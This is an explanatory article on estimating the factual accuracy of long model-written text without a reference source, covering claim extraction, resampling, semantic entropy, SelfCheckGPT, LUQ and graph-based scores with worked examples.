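# Scoring the truth of long model-written text from the model's own uncertainty about its claims

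## How can a text be scored for truth without a source to check it against?

Large language models write by predicting how a text is likely to continue, and their long answers usually mix true statements with false ones that read just as fluently. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimate that checking one short biography by hand takes about nine minutes, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate which statements are true without looking anything up. The usual approach is to split the text into separate factual statements, have the model produce each piece of information several more times, and treat agreement among the repeats as a sign of truth.

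An example from Tian and colleagues, a model-written biography of the musician Yo-Yo Ma, shows why the text needs to be split into claims. The biography correctly gives Ma's birthplace as Paris but puts his birth in 1951, four years too early. It calls him a flutist, though he plays the cello, and credits him with best-selling albums alongside the "violinist" Lang Lang, who is a pianist. Judging the whole biography "false" or "partly true" wouldn't tell the reader which claims are correct.

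Counting a text as true only if every statement in it is right also hides large differences between texts. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compares two biographies, one with 66.7% of its statements supported by the source and the other with 10%. Both would score zero under that rule. Judging each sentence separately only partly solves the problem, because ChatGPT's sentences in early 2023 averaged 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. Most work on long texts has since scored atomic claims, which are short, self-contained statements that each carry one piece of information.

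Newer models still score lower when graded by sentence or whole answer than by claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) graded biographies by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found 72% of the claims correct but only 46% of the sentences. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 79% and 53%. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, released with GPT-5 in August 2025, shows that the older model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 22.0% of its answers. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported error rates roughly 60% lower than the previous default model's, on prompts the company had picked for their difficulty. As errors become rarer, the remaining ones are harder for a reader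 to spot.

OpenAI's grader for those last figures could search the web, which makes it a reference-based check, one that judges a claim by whether an outside source supports it. The best-known check of this kind is FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues, which reports the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. A reference-free score uses only a model's outputs or internal signals. The case for it is strongest when a suitable source is missing or hard to find. Tian and colleagues give the examples of niche subjects that no good document covers and tasks where a search is unlikely to fetch the right one. Retrieval can fail even within Wikipedia. Min and colleagues found that their human annotators had rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the Romanian newspaper *Românul*, a job mentioned on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's.

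### Sampling, temperature and the probability of a text

At each step of writing, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then picks one by a weighted random draw. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 1, the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, while raising it to 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

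Sampling temperature strongly affects methods that measure agreement between a model's answers. At a low temperature, a model repeats itself because sampling favors the most likely words more strongly. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, warn that such consistency does not imply that the answer is correct.

The token probabilities seem to offer a shortcut that needs no repeats at all. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, or, in logarithms,

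log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x),

where x is the prompt, y the text and yⱼ its j-th token. One could then treat probable texts as probably true. The obvious trouble is length, since a hundred tokens with a probability of 90% each multiply out to about 0.003%. Averaging the logarithms over the number of tokens removes that problem, but deeper ones remain.

Much of a text's improbability has nothing to do with facts. A model that is certain about the capital of France may still divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A long passage involves many such choices of wording and style, as well as choices about how many facts to include and in what order. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, considered regenerating a biography one sentence at a time and noticed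 that the new sentence would often cover a different part of the person's life, such as family on one run and profession on the next. The model's uncertainty there is about what to mention next, and both facts may be true. A wrong birth year, however, affects only a token or two and barely changes the text's total improbability.

How well the probability of a whole text tracks its truth depends on the model. Bouchard and colleagues correlated the length-adjusted probability of each biography with the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported (0 means no linear relation, 1 a perfect one). The correlation was only 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. The best scores built from separate claims did better on every model, reaching 0.60 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and above 0.7 for both Geminis. A single score for the whole text also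 cannot show which sentence is wrong.

### Confidence as a sign of truth

Scoring claims one at a time assumes that a model's confidence in an answer tracks how likely that answer is to be right. Much of the later work traces this assumption to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models, now long superseded, with up to 52 billion parameters. When the models chose among lettered options, the probabilities they gave the letters matched how often those letters were right. The models also wrote their own answers and then estimated the probability that each was true. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

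The lettered tests measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that are true. With good calibration, about 80 of every 100 claims that score 0.8 are true. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting claims into bins by confidence, then averaging the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of true claims. If half the claims score 0.9 and 70% of them are true, while the other half score 0.6 and 60% of them are true, the gaps are 0.2 and 0 and the error is 0.1.

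In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence, measured by resampling its answers, matches its accuracy. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 such experiments on models from four families. Base models, which have had only the initial training to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

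Their explanation starts with a base model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. The model would predict text better if it shifted some probability away from its top answers, and training for prediction tends to find improvements that easy. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its own answers will be distributed. It also applies only to training that scores a model on how well it predicts text. This includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant by continuing the training on example answers. It excludes reinforcement learning and related methods, which developers often add afterwards, because these reward preferred answers instead and create no such pressure towards calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found many assistant models miscalibrated, most often through overconfidence.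 When they compared three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning alone were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between answers.

Written-out reasoning also broke the match, but in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned before answering grade-school mathematics questions, their most common answer was almost always right but led by only a small margin, so its share understated its reliability. Nearly all publicly used models have had reinforcement learning, and many reason at length, so we can't assume without testing that a 70% share from one of them means a 70% chance of truth.

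A poorly calibrated score can still be useful, because many uses require only that true claims score higher than false ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false claims score 0.7 and 0.2, the true claim scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

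Dividing every score by ten would ruin the calibration without changing the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the claims. In practice, too, scores can rank claims well and be poorly calibrated. In some of Bouchard and colleagues' trials, PageRank ranked claims better than any other score tested, while its expected calibration error stayed above 0.6. Most of the other claim scores were better calibrated, though few had an error below 0.1. An editor can use scores like these to decide which claims to check first, but not to estimate how many of them are wrong.

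### Confabulations and consistent errors

A good ranking still depends on what kind of mistakes the model makes. Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Some runs gave the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and others gave KRAS G12D. They call false statements like this confabulations, meaning that they are arbitrary and change with the random draw. Resampling exposes them because the answers disagree.

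Now suppose the model had answered G12D on all ten runs. This wrong answer would score as high as any correct one could. Consistent errors like this can come from a misconception that was common in the training data, a systematic fault in reasoning, or outdated information. Kang and colleagues give the example of how many goals Lionel Messi has scored this year. A model without access to current information may repeat an old total, and its confidence will not indicate that the total is outdated.

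Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee factuality. The distinction between confabulations and consistent errors also affects how to read published results. Researchers usually compute AUROC against every error in the test set, whatever its cause, so a method that caught every confabulation would still score below 1 on a model that also made consistent errors. How far below would depend on that model's mix of errors.

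### Cutting, scoring and combining

The methods all cut the text into units, score each unit, and combine the scores, following the three stages that Bouchard and colleagues describe.

Ordinary software can easily split a text into sentences, but extracting atomic claims takes a language model, which need not be the one that wrote the text. There are three main ways to score a claim. Question resampling turns the claim into a question, samples several answers and measures how far they agree, for instance by semantic entropy, which rises as the answers spread across different meanings. In whole-text resampling, the model writes the full answer several times, and the score reflects how many versions support the claim. Direct confidence methods ask the model about the claim, or read its token probabilities or internal states, without comparing answers.

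Both kinds of resampling need a way to decide when two differently worded texts agree, and most researchers use entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ma is a cellist from Paris" entails "Ma is a musician", but the reverse does not hold, because a musician might play another instrument or come from another city. Two texts mean the same thing when each entails the other. Researchers usually test for entailment with a natural language inference model, a smaller program that takes two texts and estimates the probability that one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither.

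In an invented example of the last stage, four claims from the Yo-Yo Ma biography score 0.9 (the birth in Paris), 0.4 (the year 1951), 0.2 (the flute) and 0.7 (a performance at the Sydney Opera House). These are claim-level scores, and a cut-off of 0.5 flags the year and the flute. The average of all four, 0.55, is the response-level score.

Simply averaging the claim scores worked well when Bouchard and colleagues compared it with alternatives. Using the lowest claim score for the whole answer reduced the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average, because one doubtful claim reveals little about the accuracy of the rest. The researchers still see a use for the minimum in high-risk settings, where even one unsupported claim may be unacceptable.

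The average rests on two assumptions, both of which Min and colleagues acknowledge for FActScore. It gives every claim equal weight, so an error about a middle name lowers the score as much as an error about a cause of death. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with three safe claims can outscore a far more informative one with thirty claims, most of them true.

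## How does asking about each fact again produce a score?

Tian and colleagues built a version of question resampling in 2023 to score short biographies and answers to medical questions. The texts came from Llama-1-7B, a small model that newer ones have long outperformed.

### From a claim to a score

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 first lists the atomic claims in the text. For the Yo-Yo Ma biography, the list begins with his birth in 1951 and his birthplace, Paris. GPT-3.5 then rewrites each claim as a question, following examples in its prompt. One example turns the statement that Hillary Clinton was born in 1947 into "In what year was Hillary Clinton born?"

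Badly worded questions can make a confident model look unsure. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello. The question "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could be answered with a sport, while "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could not. If half the answers to the first question were "cello" and half were "basketball", the claim would get a low score even if the model always answered "cello" to the second.

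A question that contains the claim causes the opposite problem. One of the example questions that Tian and colleagues give GPT-3.5 for medical texts asks whether the signs of breast cancer include a lump in or near the breast. The only possible answers are "yes" and "no", so the more common answer always makes up at least half of the total. A model that answered at random 20 times would still score 0.59 on average.

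Llama-1-7B then answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the equivalent answers. The simpler of two rules treats answers as equivalent if they contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "in" and "the". Under this rule, "Paris" matches "in Paris" but not "the French capital". The other rule uses GPT-3.5 to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

The claim's score is the largest-group share. If N answers fall into k groups of sizes n₁ to nₖ, then

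largest-group share = max(n₁, …, nₖ) / N.

The response-level score is the average of these shares over all the claims. The model that answers the questions has the role that Wikipedia has in FActScore.

Tian and colleagues also describe a variant that needs neither GPT-3.5 nor any questions. Software picks out the named entities in a text, such as people, places and organizations. Starting from the text before each name, the model writes the name again 20 times, and the score is again the share of those samples in the largest group. In the Yo-Yo Ma biography, the model would rewrite "Paris" after "born in 1951 in", and "Lang Lang" after "renowned violinist". "Flutist" is not a name, so this method would not test the false claim about Ma's instrument. The preceding words also affect the result, because a model that has just written "violinist" will probably continue with a violinist, whether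 or not Ma worked with one. For the medical answers, Tian and colleagues resampled noun phrases instead of names. In their training experiments, scoring full claims generally worked better than scoring entities.

### Semantic entropy over several questions

A single question may miss the point of a claim, so Farquhar and colleagues used six per claim. They had a language model split paragraph-length biographies, written by a 2023 version of GPT-4, into claims, which they also call factoids. The model then wrote questions that each claim might have answered. The researchers prompted it for three questions at a time, with short answers, and told it not to write yes-or-no questions or use specific facts from the claim. They ran the prompt twice because one run sometimes misses an obvious aspect of the claim. Even so, they call this step the main source of errors in the procedure.

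GPT-4 then answers each question three times, using as few words as possible. Its prompt includes the biography up to that point. A natural language inference model helps group the three new answers and the original claim by meaning.

Grouping texts only when each entails the other can be too strict. In a test on single questions, some answers dated the launch of BSkyB's digital television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers were put in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues relaxed the rule to group two texts if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

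The method then computes the entropy of the groups. If M texts fall into k groups, with nᵢ texts in group i, the discrete semantic entropy is

H = − Σᵢ (nᵢ / M) ln(nᵢ / M),

where the sum runs over the k groups. H is 0 when all the texts share one meaning and rises to ln M when no two of them agree. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Averaging H over the six questions gives the claim's score, and a high value marks the claim as doubtful.

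The formula is called "discrete" because it uses only the number of texts in each group. The original version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group. Those probabilities were not available for GPT-4 at the time, and the two versions performed about equally well on open models.

The method handles refusals separately, because three answers of "unknown" would otherwise form a single group and look like certainty. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "not available" or "unclear", the method sets the uncertainty to its maximum.

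Suppose that 20 answers to one question fall into groups of 12, 5 and 3. The largest-group share is 12/20, or 0.60. The entropy is −(0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.15 ln 0.15), or 0.94 nats. The table gives the same two scores for other splits.

| How 20 answers split | Largest-group share | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 agree | 1.00 | 0 |
| 18 / 2 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 12 / 8 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
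| 12 / 5 / 3 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 12, and 8 that all differ | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| All 20 differ | 0.05 | 3.00 |

In three of these splits, the largest group has 60% of the answers, but the entropies are very different because entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. Entropy can therefore distinguish scattered guesses from a split between two candidates. It's not obvious that this helps to judge the leading answer, since its share is the same in all three cases. When Tian and colleagues trained models on both kinds of score, neither was consistently better.

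Entropies based on different numbers of texts are not directly comparable. The maximum is 3.00 nats for 20 texts but only 1.39 for the four that Farquhar and colleagues use. Four texts also allow only five values (0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39), but averaging over six questions makes the final score much less coarse.

### Consistency among answers and agreement with the claim

The largest-group share can give a false claim a high score because it measures how consistent the answers are with each other, without comparing them to the text. Suppose the biography gives Ma's birth year as 1951, while 18 of the 20 answers give 1955 and two give 1951. The share is 0.90, the same as it would be if the biography gave 1955.

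The alternative is to measure agreement with the claim, meaning the fraction of answers that match what the text says:

agreement = (number of answers that match the claim) / N.

Here the agreement is 2/20, or 0.10, which correctly marks 1951 as doubtful.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Tian and colleagues add a second score, called expected confidence, which rates the question rather than the answer in the text. They treat a biography as the result of a series of questions put to the model, and they want to know which questions tend to produce correct claims. Expected confidence is the sum of the squared group shares. If a model gives 1955 as Ma's birth year 70% of the time and 1953 the other 30%, the expected confidence is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

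The squares come from assuming that the model is calibrated and writes each answer as often as it gives that answer when asked. It then writes 1955 with probability 0.7 and is right 70% of the time when it does, and it writes 1953 with probability 0.3 and is right 30% of the time. The largest-group share instead fits a model that always writes its most probable answer. Expected confidence is also the average agreement across all the claims the model might have written, so it still doesn't depend on which one appears in the text.

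The largest-group share and the agreement are equal when a text contains the model's most common answer, and differ only when it contains a less common one. Less common answers should be rare if the model wrote at a low temperature, but at temperature 1, an answer with 10% of the probability will appear in about one text in ten. This analysis is based on the definitions rather than on experimental results.

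Those rare cases can account for many of the errors. If 100 claims each have a 90/10 split between the right answer and a wrong one, and the model writes in the same proportions, about 90 claims will be true and 10 false. The largest-group share gives all 100 claims 0.90, so it can't separate the true ones from the false ones and its AUROC is 0.5. Agreement gives the true claims 0.90 and the false ones 0.10, so its AUROC is 1.

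Consistency makes more sense for steering a model toward subjects it knows well, as Tian and colleagues wanted to do. Agreement is the better measure for an editor who needs to find the false sentences in a finished text.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues falls between the two, because it includes the original claim in the set of texts. They explain that this keeps the score grounded in the claim and helps to reveal when the model has interpreted a question in an unintended way. The entropy is 0 if the three new answers agree with one another and with the claim, and 0.56 if they agree with one another but not with the claim. It is also 0.56 if two answers agree with the claim and the third differs, although the claim looks much safer in that case. Including the claim also has less effect as the number of answers grows. Adding it to the 18/2 split gives an entropy of 0.31 if it joins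 the larger group and 0.41 if it joins the smaller one.

Both kinds of score can mislead when a question has many correct answers. For example, the Yo-Yo Ma biography mentions a performance at the Sydney Opera House. A well-informed model asked to name a venue where Ma has performed could give 20 different true answers, so both its consistency and its agreement with the claim would be low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) caution in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that such scores measure the diversity of answers rather than factual error.

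Measuring agreement also doesn't help when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested agreement on 99 trivia questions. Each model answered every question once, then three more times, and the score was the fraction of new answers that matched the original. The AUROC was 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. All three new answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the AUROC figures are imprecise. Three new answers also allow only four possible scores, so many questions tie.

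### How many answers are enough?

Longer texts require more answers. The biographies in Tian and colleagues' tests had about 20 claims each, so each biography needed roughly 400 answers. Farquhar and colleagues needed 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims in their 21 biographies. The answers are short, but the model has to generate each one separately.

Grouping the answers takes more computation. Comparing every pair would take 10 comparisons for five answers and 190 for 20. Farquhar and colleagues avoid most of these by checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group. When all 20 answers agree, 19 comparisons are enough. In a blog post about the method, they write that around five answers to a question are plenty and that the total computation is roughly ten times that of a plain answer. Their published tests on single questions used ten answers per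 question.

Small samples make a model look more certain than it is when certainty is measured by the share of answers in the largest group. If a model is evenly divided between two answers, the true share is 0.50, but the measured share averages 0.59 with 20 samples and 0.75 with three, and it is always 1 with one sample. The share of answers that agree with a claim is correct on average at any sample size, but individual results are much noisier when the sample is small.

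Entropy comes out too low for a related reason. A small sample misses some of the answers a model could give. McCabe and colleagues measured this effect on five models of up to 12 billion parameters. They approximated the true entropy using 100 answers, weighted by their probabilities. On average, the discrete formula with ten answers gave a lower value.

McCabe and colleagues corrected for unseen answers by adapting a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method relies mainly on the number of answers that appear only once. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the ten appear only once, so the method estimates that unseen answers account for 30% of the model's probability. It scales the observed shares down to 70% of their size, then gives extra weight to rare answers to compensate for similar ones the sample probably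 missed. In this example, the standard ecological correction raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81 nats.

McCabe and colleagues' version also uses the entailment probabilities between answers to estimate the number of possible meanings. It was closer to the 100-answer value than the uncorrected formula was for every model and dataset they tried. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model.

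A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't necessarily make errors much easier to find, since AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. In the same experiments, an estimate of how many different meanings the model could produce detected wrong answers better than any of the entropy estimates. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) introduces another correction for small samples. It searches for an estimate of the unseen probability that comes back unchanged when put into the formula for the expected unseen probability. Across 72 simulated distributions with ten samples each, its entropy estimates were more accurate overall than those of established methods. A version adapted to detect wrong answers from language models came third among the methods compared.

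Better estimates matter more when a model can give only a few answers. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) take a Bayesian approach. They start with a prior belief about how the model's probability is divided among meanings and update it with each answer. They also use the probability of each answer's exact wording. If the model gave "It's Paris" a probability of 40%, then the meaning "Paris" must have at least 40%. The score is the average entropy under the updated belief.

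The variance of this belief measures how uncertain the estimate is. The method keeps requesting answers until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more answers. With the number of answers varying by question, Ciosek and colleagues' method needed 59% as many answers as Farquhar and colleagues' method to reach the same AUROC.

Ciosek and colleagues also ran tests with a fixed number of answers per question, on three models and four sets of questions. With two answers, the AUROC averaged over all 12 combinations was 0.75 for the Bayesian method and 0.68 for the discrete formula. With five answers, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76. The Bayesian method can work with a single answer, because an answer whose wording has a probability close to 1 leaves almost no probability for other answers.

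The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide, and in these tests it used 200 training questions to learn how many different meanings to expect. Ciosek and colleagues tested it only on separate questions, so the savings may not hold for questions that a program writes from the claims in a long text.

Asking for more than about ten answers improves the score only slightly. *HEDGE* (2025), which tested error detection for models that answer questions about medical images, found that going beyond about 10 to 15 samples rarely raised the AUROC by more than 0.01 to 0.02. The test did not isolate the effect of adding samples, because each increase also added more distorted copies of the image.

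For ranking claims, five to ten answers per question therefore seem reasonable, or fewer if each claim has several questions. More answers can't fix a badly worded question, which is a reason to use some of the computation for more questions instead. The questions may also be unnecessary, since Bouchard and colleagues found that checking whether other full-length answers entail a claim worked as well as or better than more complex claim scores.

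## Can each fact be checked against other full-length answers instead?

In whole-text resampling, a program sends the original prompt to the model several more times and checks each claim in the first answer against the new answers. The same new answers can be used to check every claim, and the method uses no questions, so bad wording in them can't distort the scores. It also measures agreement with the claim by design. The main difficulty is that a new answer may not mention the point.

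### Comparing a sentence with other versions of the text

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied this idea to sentences. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, at temperature 0, which removes randomness from word choice. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each at temperature 1. Human annotators rated only 27% of the 1,908 original sentences as accurate, so errors were much more common than in text from newer models.

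Manakul and colleagues tried five ways to compare an original sentence with the new versions. The table shows how well each method's scores, averaged over a passage, correlated with the annotators' ratings.

| Method | How it compares the texts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Finds the most similar sentence in each new version, using numerical representations of the words | 0.58 |
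| Question answering | Answers multiple-choice questions from the original passage and from each new version, then counts the mismatches | 0.61 |
| Word counts | Finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the versions | 0.65 |
| Natural language inference | Estimates the probability that each new version contradicts the sentence | 0.74 |
| Prompting | Asks a language model whether each new version supports the sentence | 0.78 |

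Similar wording doesn't reliably show that two answers agree. "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955" differ by one number, but they can't both be true. Counting words is simpler but worked better, presumably because an invented name or date seldom appears in the other answers.

In the prompting method, ChatGPT answered "yes" or "no" to whether each new version supported the sentence being checked. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, so a high average marks the sentence as doubtful. GPT-3 could also check its own text this way, but weaker models of the time could not. Manakul and colleagues considered natural language inference more practical because it performed nearly as well as prompting and needed much less computation.

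The method doesn't need twenty versions. With four, the correlation for ChatGPT's verdicts fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Bouchard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in newer models when they scored claims against full-length answers. Going from one new answer to three raised the AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01.

### Average support

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, scored support instead of contradiction. For a claim c and N new answers r₁ to r_N, the average support is

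support(c) = (1/N) Σₖ P(rₖ entails c),

where a natural language inference model estimates each probability. If the verdicts are simply yes or no, the formula reduces to a count:

support(c) = (number of answers that entail c) / N.

The count treats each claim separately, but *IUQ* (2026) points out that a false statement early in an answer can influence what the model writes next.

Zhang and colleagues preferred entailment to contradiction because an answer that doesn't contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. Their choice makes no difference to the score of a single sentence, though. Like Manakul and colleagues, they discard the estimated probability that the answer neither entails nor contradicts the sentence, and rescale the other two probabilities to add up to 1. The support for a sentence is therefore 1 minus its contradiction score.

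The real difference is in how LUQ scores a whole response. It averages the support over all the sentences in the original answer, then does the same for every new answer, comparing each with all the others. With the original included, there are N + 1 answers, and the uncertainty is

U = 1 − (1/(N + 1)) Σᵢ (average support for the sentences in answer i).

This score measures the model's uncertainty about a subject rather than the accuracy of one text. Even so, in the biography test, its correlation with the original answer's FActScore was 0.01 to 0.07 stronger than the SelfCheckGPT score's for all six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Averaging over more texts probably makes the score less noisy.

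A score for the subject can also help choose between models. Zhang and colleagues gave the same prompts to Tulu-2-70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Vicuna-33B and kept the answer from whichever model had the lowest uncertainty. The average FActScore was 52.8%, compared with 47.2% for the best single model.

Replacing sentences with atomic claims strengthened LUQ's correlation with FActScore by another 0.02 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues caution that this comparison may be unfair to other methods, because ChatGPT split the text into claims for both the uncertainty score and FActScore.

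In their tests, the correlation weakened at low temperatures, as one would expect. It could also weaken at very high temperatures, perhaps because the answers then had too little in common for the inference model to find support.

### When an answer does not mention the claim

Suppose that, of ten new answers, six support a claim, one contradicts it and three don't mention it. If we count the answers that don't mention it against the claim, the score is 6/10, or 0.60. If we leave them out, it is 6/7, or 0.86. If we count them as support, it is 9/10, or 0.90. The table adds two more invented cases, in which the choice of rule matters much more.

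| Claim | Support / contradict / silent | Silence counts against | Silence ignored | Silence counts in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often mentioned | 6 / 1 / 3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| True but rarely mentioned | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented and never repeated | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 | No score | 1.00 |

Lowering a claim's score when answers omit it assumes that a model usually includes the facts it has learned. That is reasonable for a person's profession but not for a single concert. The score multiplies the share of answers that address a subject by the share of those that agree with the claim. For the often-mentioned claim, seven answers in ten address the point and six of those agree, so the score is 7/10 × 6/7 = 0.60. If only one biography in ten mentions Ma's performance at the Sydney Opera House, that claim scores about 0.10 even if every mention is correct.

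A score can ignore answers that don't mention a claim, on the assumption that an omission carries no information about truth. This avoids penalizing rare details, but the score may then depend on a single answer. Counting omissions in a claim's favor makes sense only if other answers would contradict a false claim. But if one biography includes an invented prize, there is no reason for the others to say that the person didn't win it.

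Omissions seem to carry some information, since a model that makes up a detail often fails to repeat it. Bouchard and colleagues compared all three ways of treating omissions on claims from five models and two sets of questions. Counting an omission against the claim gave the best AUROC in all ten combinations. It beat discarding the neutral verdict by at most about 0.04, and beat counting the omission in the claim's favor by about 0.03 to 0.09.

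The result was different when they ranked whole answers about science and geography. Counting other answers that didn't mention a claim as supporting it was among the best options, although the correlations were weaker than for biographies. One possible reason is that an average that penalizes omissions also depends on how much a model varies its choice of facts, which may differ between topics without affecting accuracy.

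LUQ discards the neutral verdict and rescales the other two, so silent answers still affect the score. Suppose the inference model gives a silent answer a 96% chance of being neutral, a 3% chance of entailing the claim and a 1% chance of contradicting it. After rescaling, the answer counts as 0.75 in favor. If the two small numbers were swapped, it would count as 0.25. With three such answers in the ten-answer example, the score would be 0.83 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, assuming that the clear verdicts count as exactly 1 or 0. Shifts of two percentage points, which may be little more than noise, can therefore change the score by 0.15.

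### Matching sentences between answers

Comparing one sentence with a long answer is also hard for an inference model, since most of the answer is about something else. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant, LUQ-Pair, that compares the sentence with each sentence of the new answer separately and keeps the highest score:

support(s) = (1/N) Σₖ maxₜ P(t entails s),

where t runs over the sentences of answer rₖ. The shorter comparisons made the verdicts more accurate, according to Zhang and colleagues, and the correlation with FActScore improved slightly for all six models. The drawback is the number of comparisons. If every answer has ten sentences, checking one answer against ten others takes 100 comparisons with whole texts but 1,000 with separate sentences.

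Matching claims instead of sentences would take even more computation. Bouchard and colleagues estimated that an answer with 25 claims and ten new versions would need about 6,250 comparisons, so they left this method out of their tests.

Keeping only the highest score can also hide a contradiction. A biography might contain one sentence that gives a different birth year and nine about other subjects. If a sentence scores high whenever it doesn't contradict the claim, any of those nine will produce a high maximum and hide the contradiction. This probably explains why that combination did no better than guessing on Bouchard and colleagues' science and geography questions, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.50 for all five models. Matching by plain entailment reached 0.57 to 0.67 on the same sentences. Rescaling has a milder form of the same problem, because the maximum tends to come from whichever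 irrelevant sentence happens to score closest to entailment.

Support for a claim can also be spread across sentences. A new biography might give Ma's birthplace in its first sentence and his instrument in its third. Neither sentence alone entails "Ma, who was born in Paris, plays the cello", although the whole biography does. Splitting the original text into atomic claims avoids most such cases.

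### Claims and answers as a graph

A claim's support count doesn't depend on which other claims appear in the same answers. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried to use that information. They sampled five or ten answers to each prompt and had a language model split five of them into claims. The model then merged the lists into one, adding a claim only if nothing already on it entailed the claim.

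The claims and the answers become the points, or nodes, of a graph. A line, or edge, connects an answer to a claim if the answer entails the claim. No edges connect two claims or two answers. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, two biographies of the Australian politician Billy Snedden both mention his election to parliament, so that claim has an edge to each. Only one mentions that he led the Liberal Party, so that claim has a single edge.

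Jiang and colleagues used network researchers' many measures of how central a node is as confidence scores. The simplest is the degree, or number of edges. A claim has one edge to each answer that entails it, so its degree is the number of supporting answers, and dividing that by the total number of answers gives the support count. The graph can therefore improve on the simple method only through a measure that uses more than the claim's own edges.

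Closeness is one such measure. It depends on the distance from a claim to every other node, where distance is the smallest number of edges that connect them:

closeness(c) = (number of other nodes) / (sum of the distances from c to them).

For graphs that fall into separate pieces, Jiang and colleagues used a version with a correction.

In an invented example, four biographies, A to D, all describe Ma as a cellist, and A, B and C also give his birthplace as Paris. Only A mentions a concert in Sydney, and only D mentions a teaching job in Rome. The concert and the job each appear in one of the four biographies, so both have a support of 0.25. But the concert has a higher closeness score, because A contains both of the common claims and D contains only the first. The distances to the seven other nodes add up to 18 for the concert and 20 for the job, which gives closeness scores of 0.39 and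 0.35.

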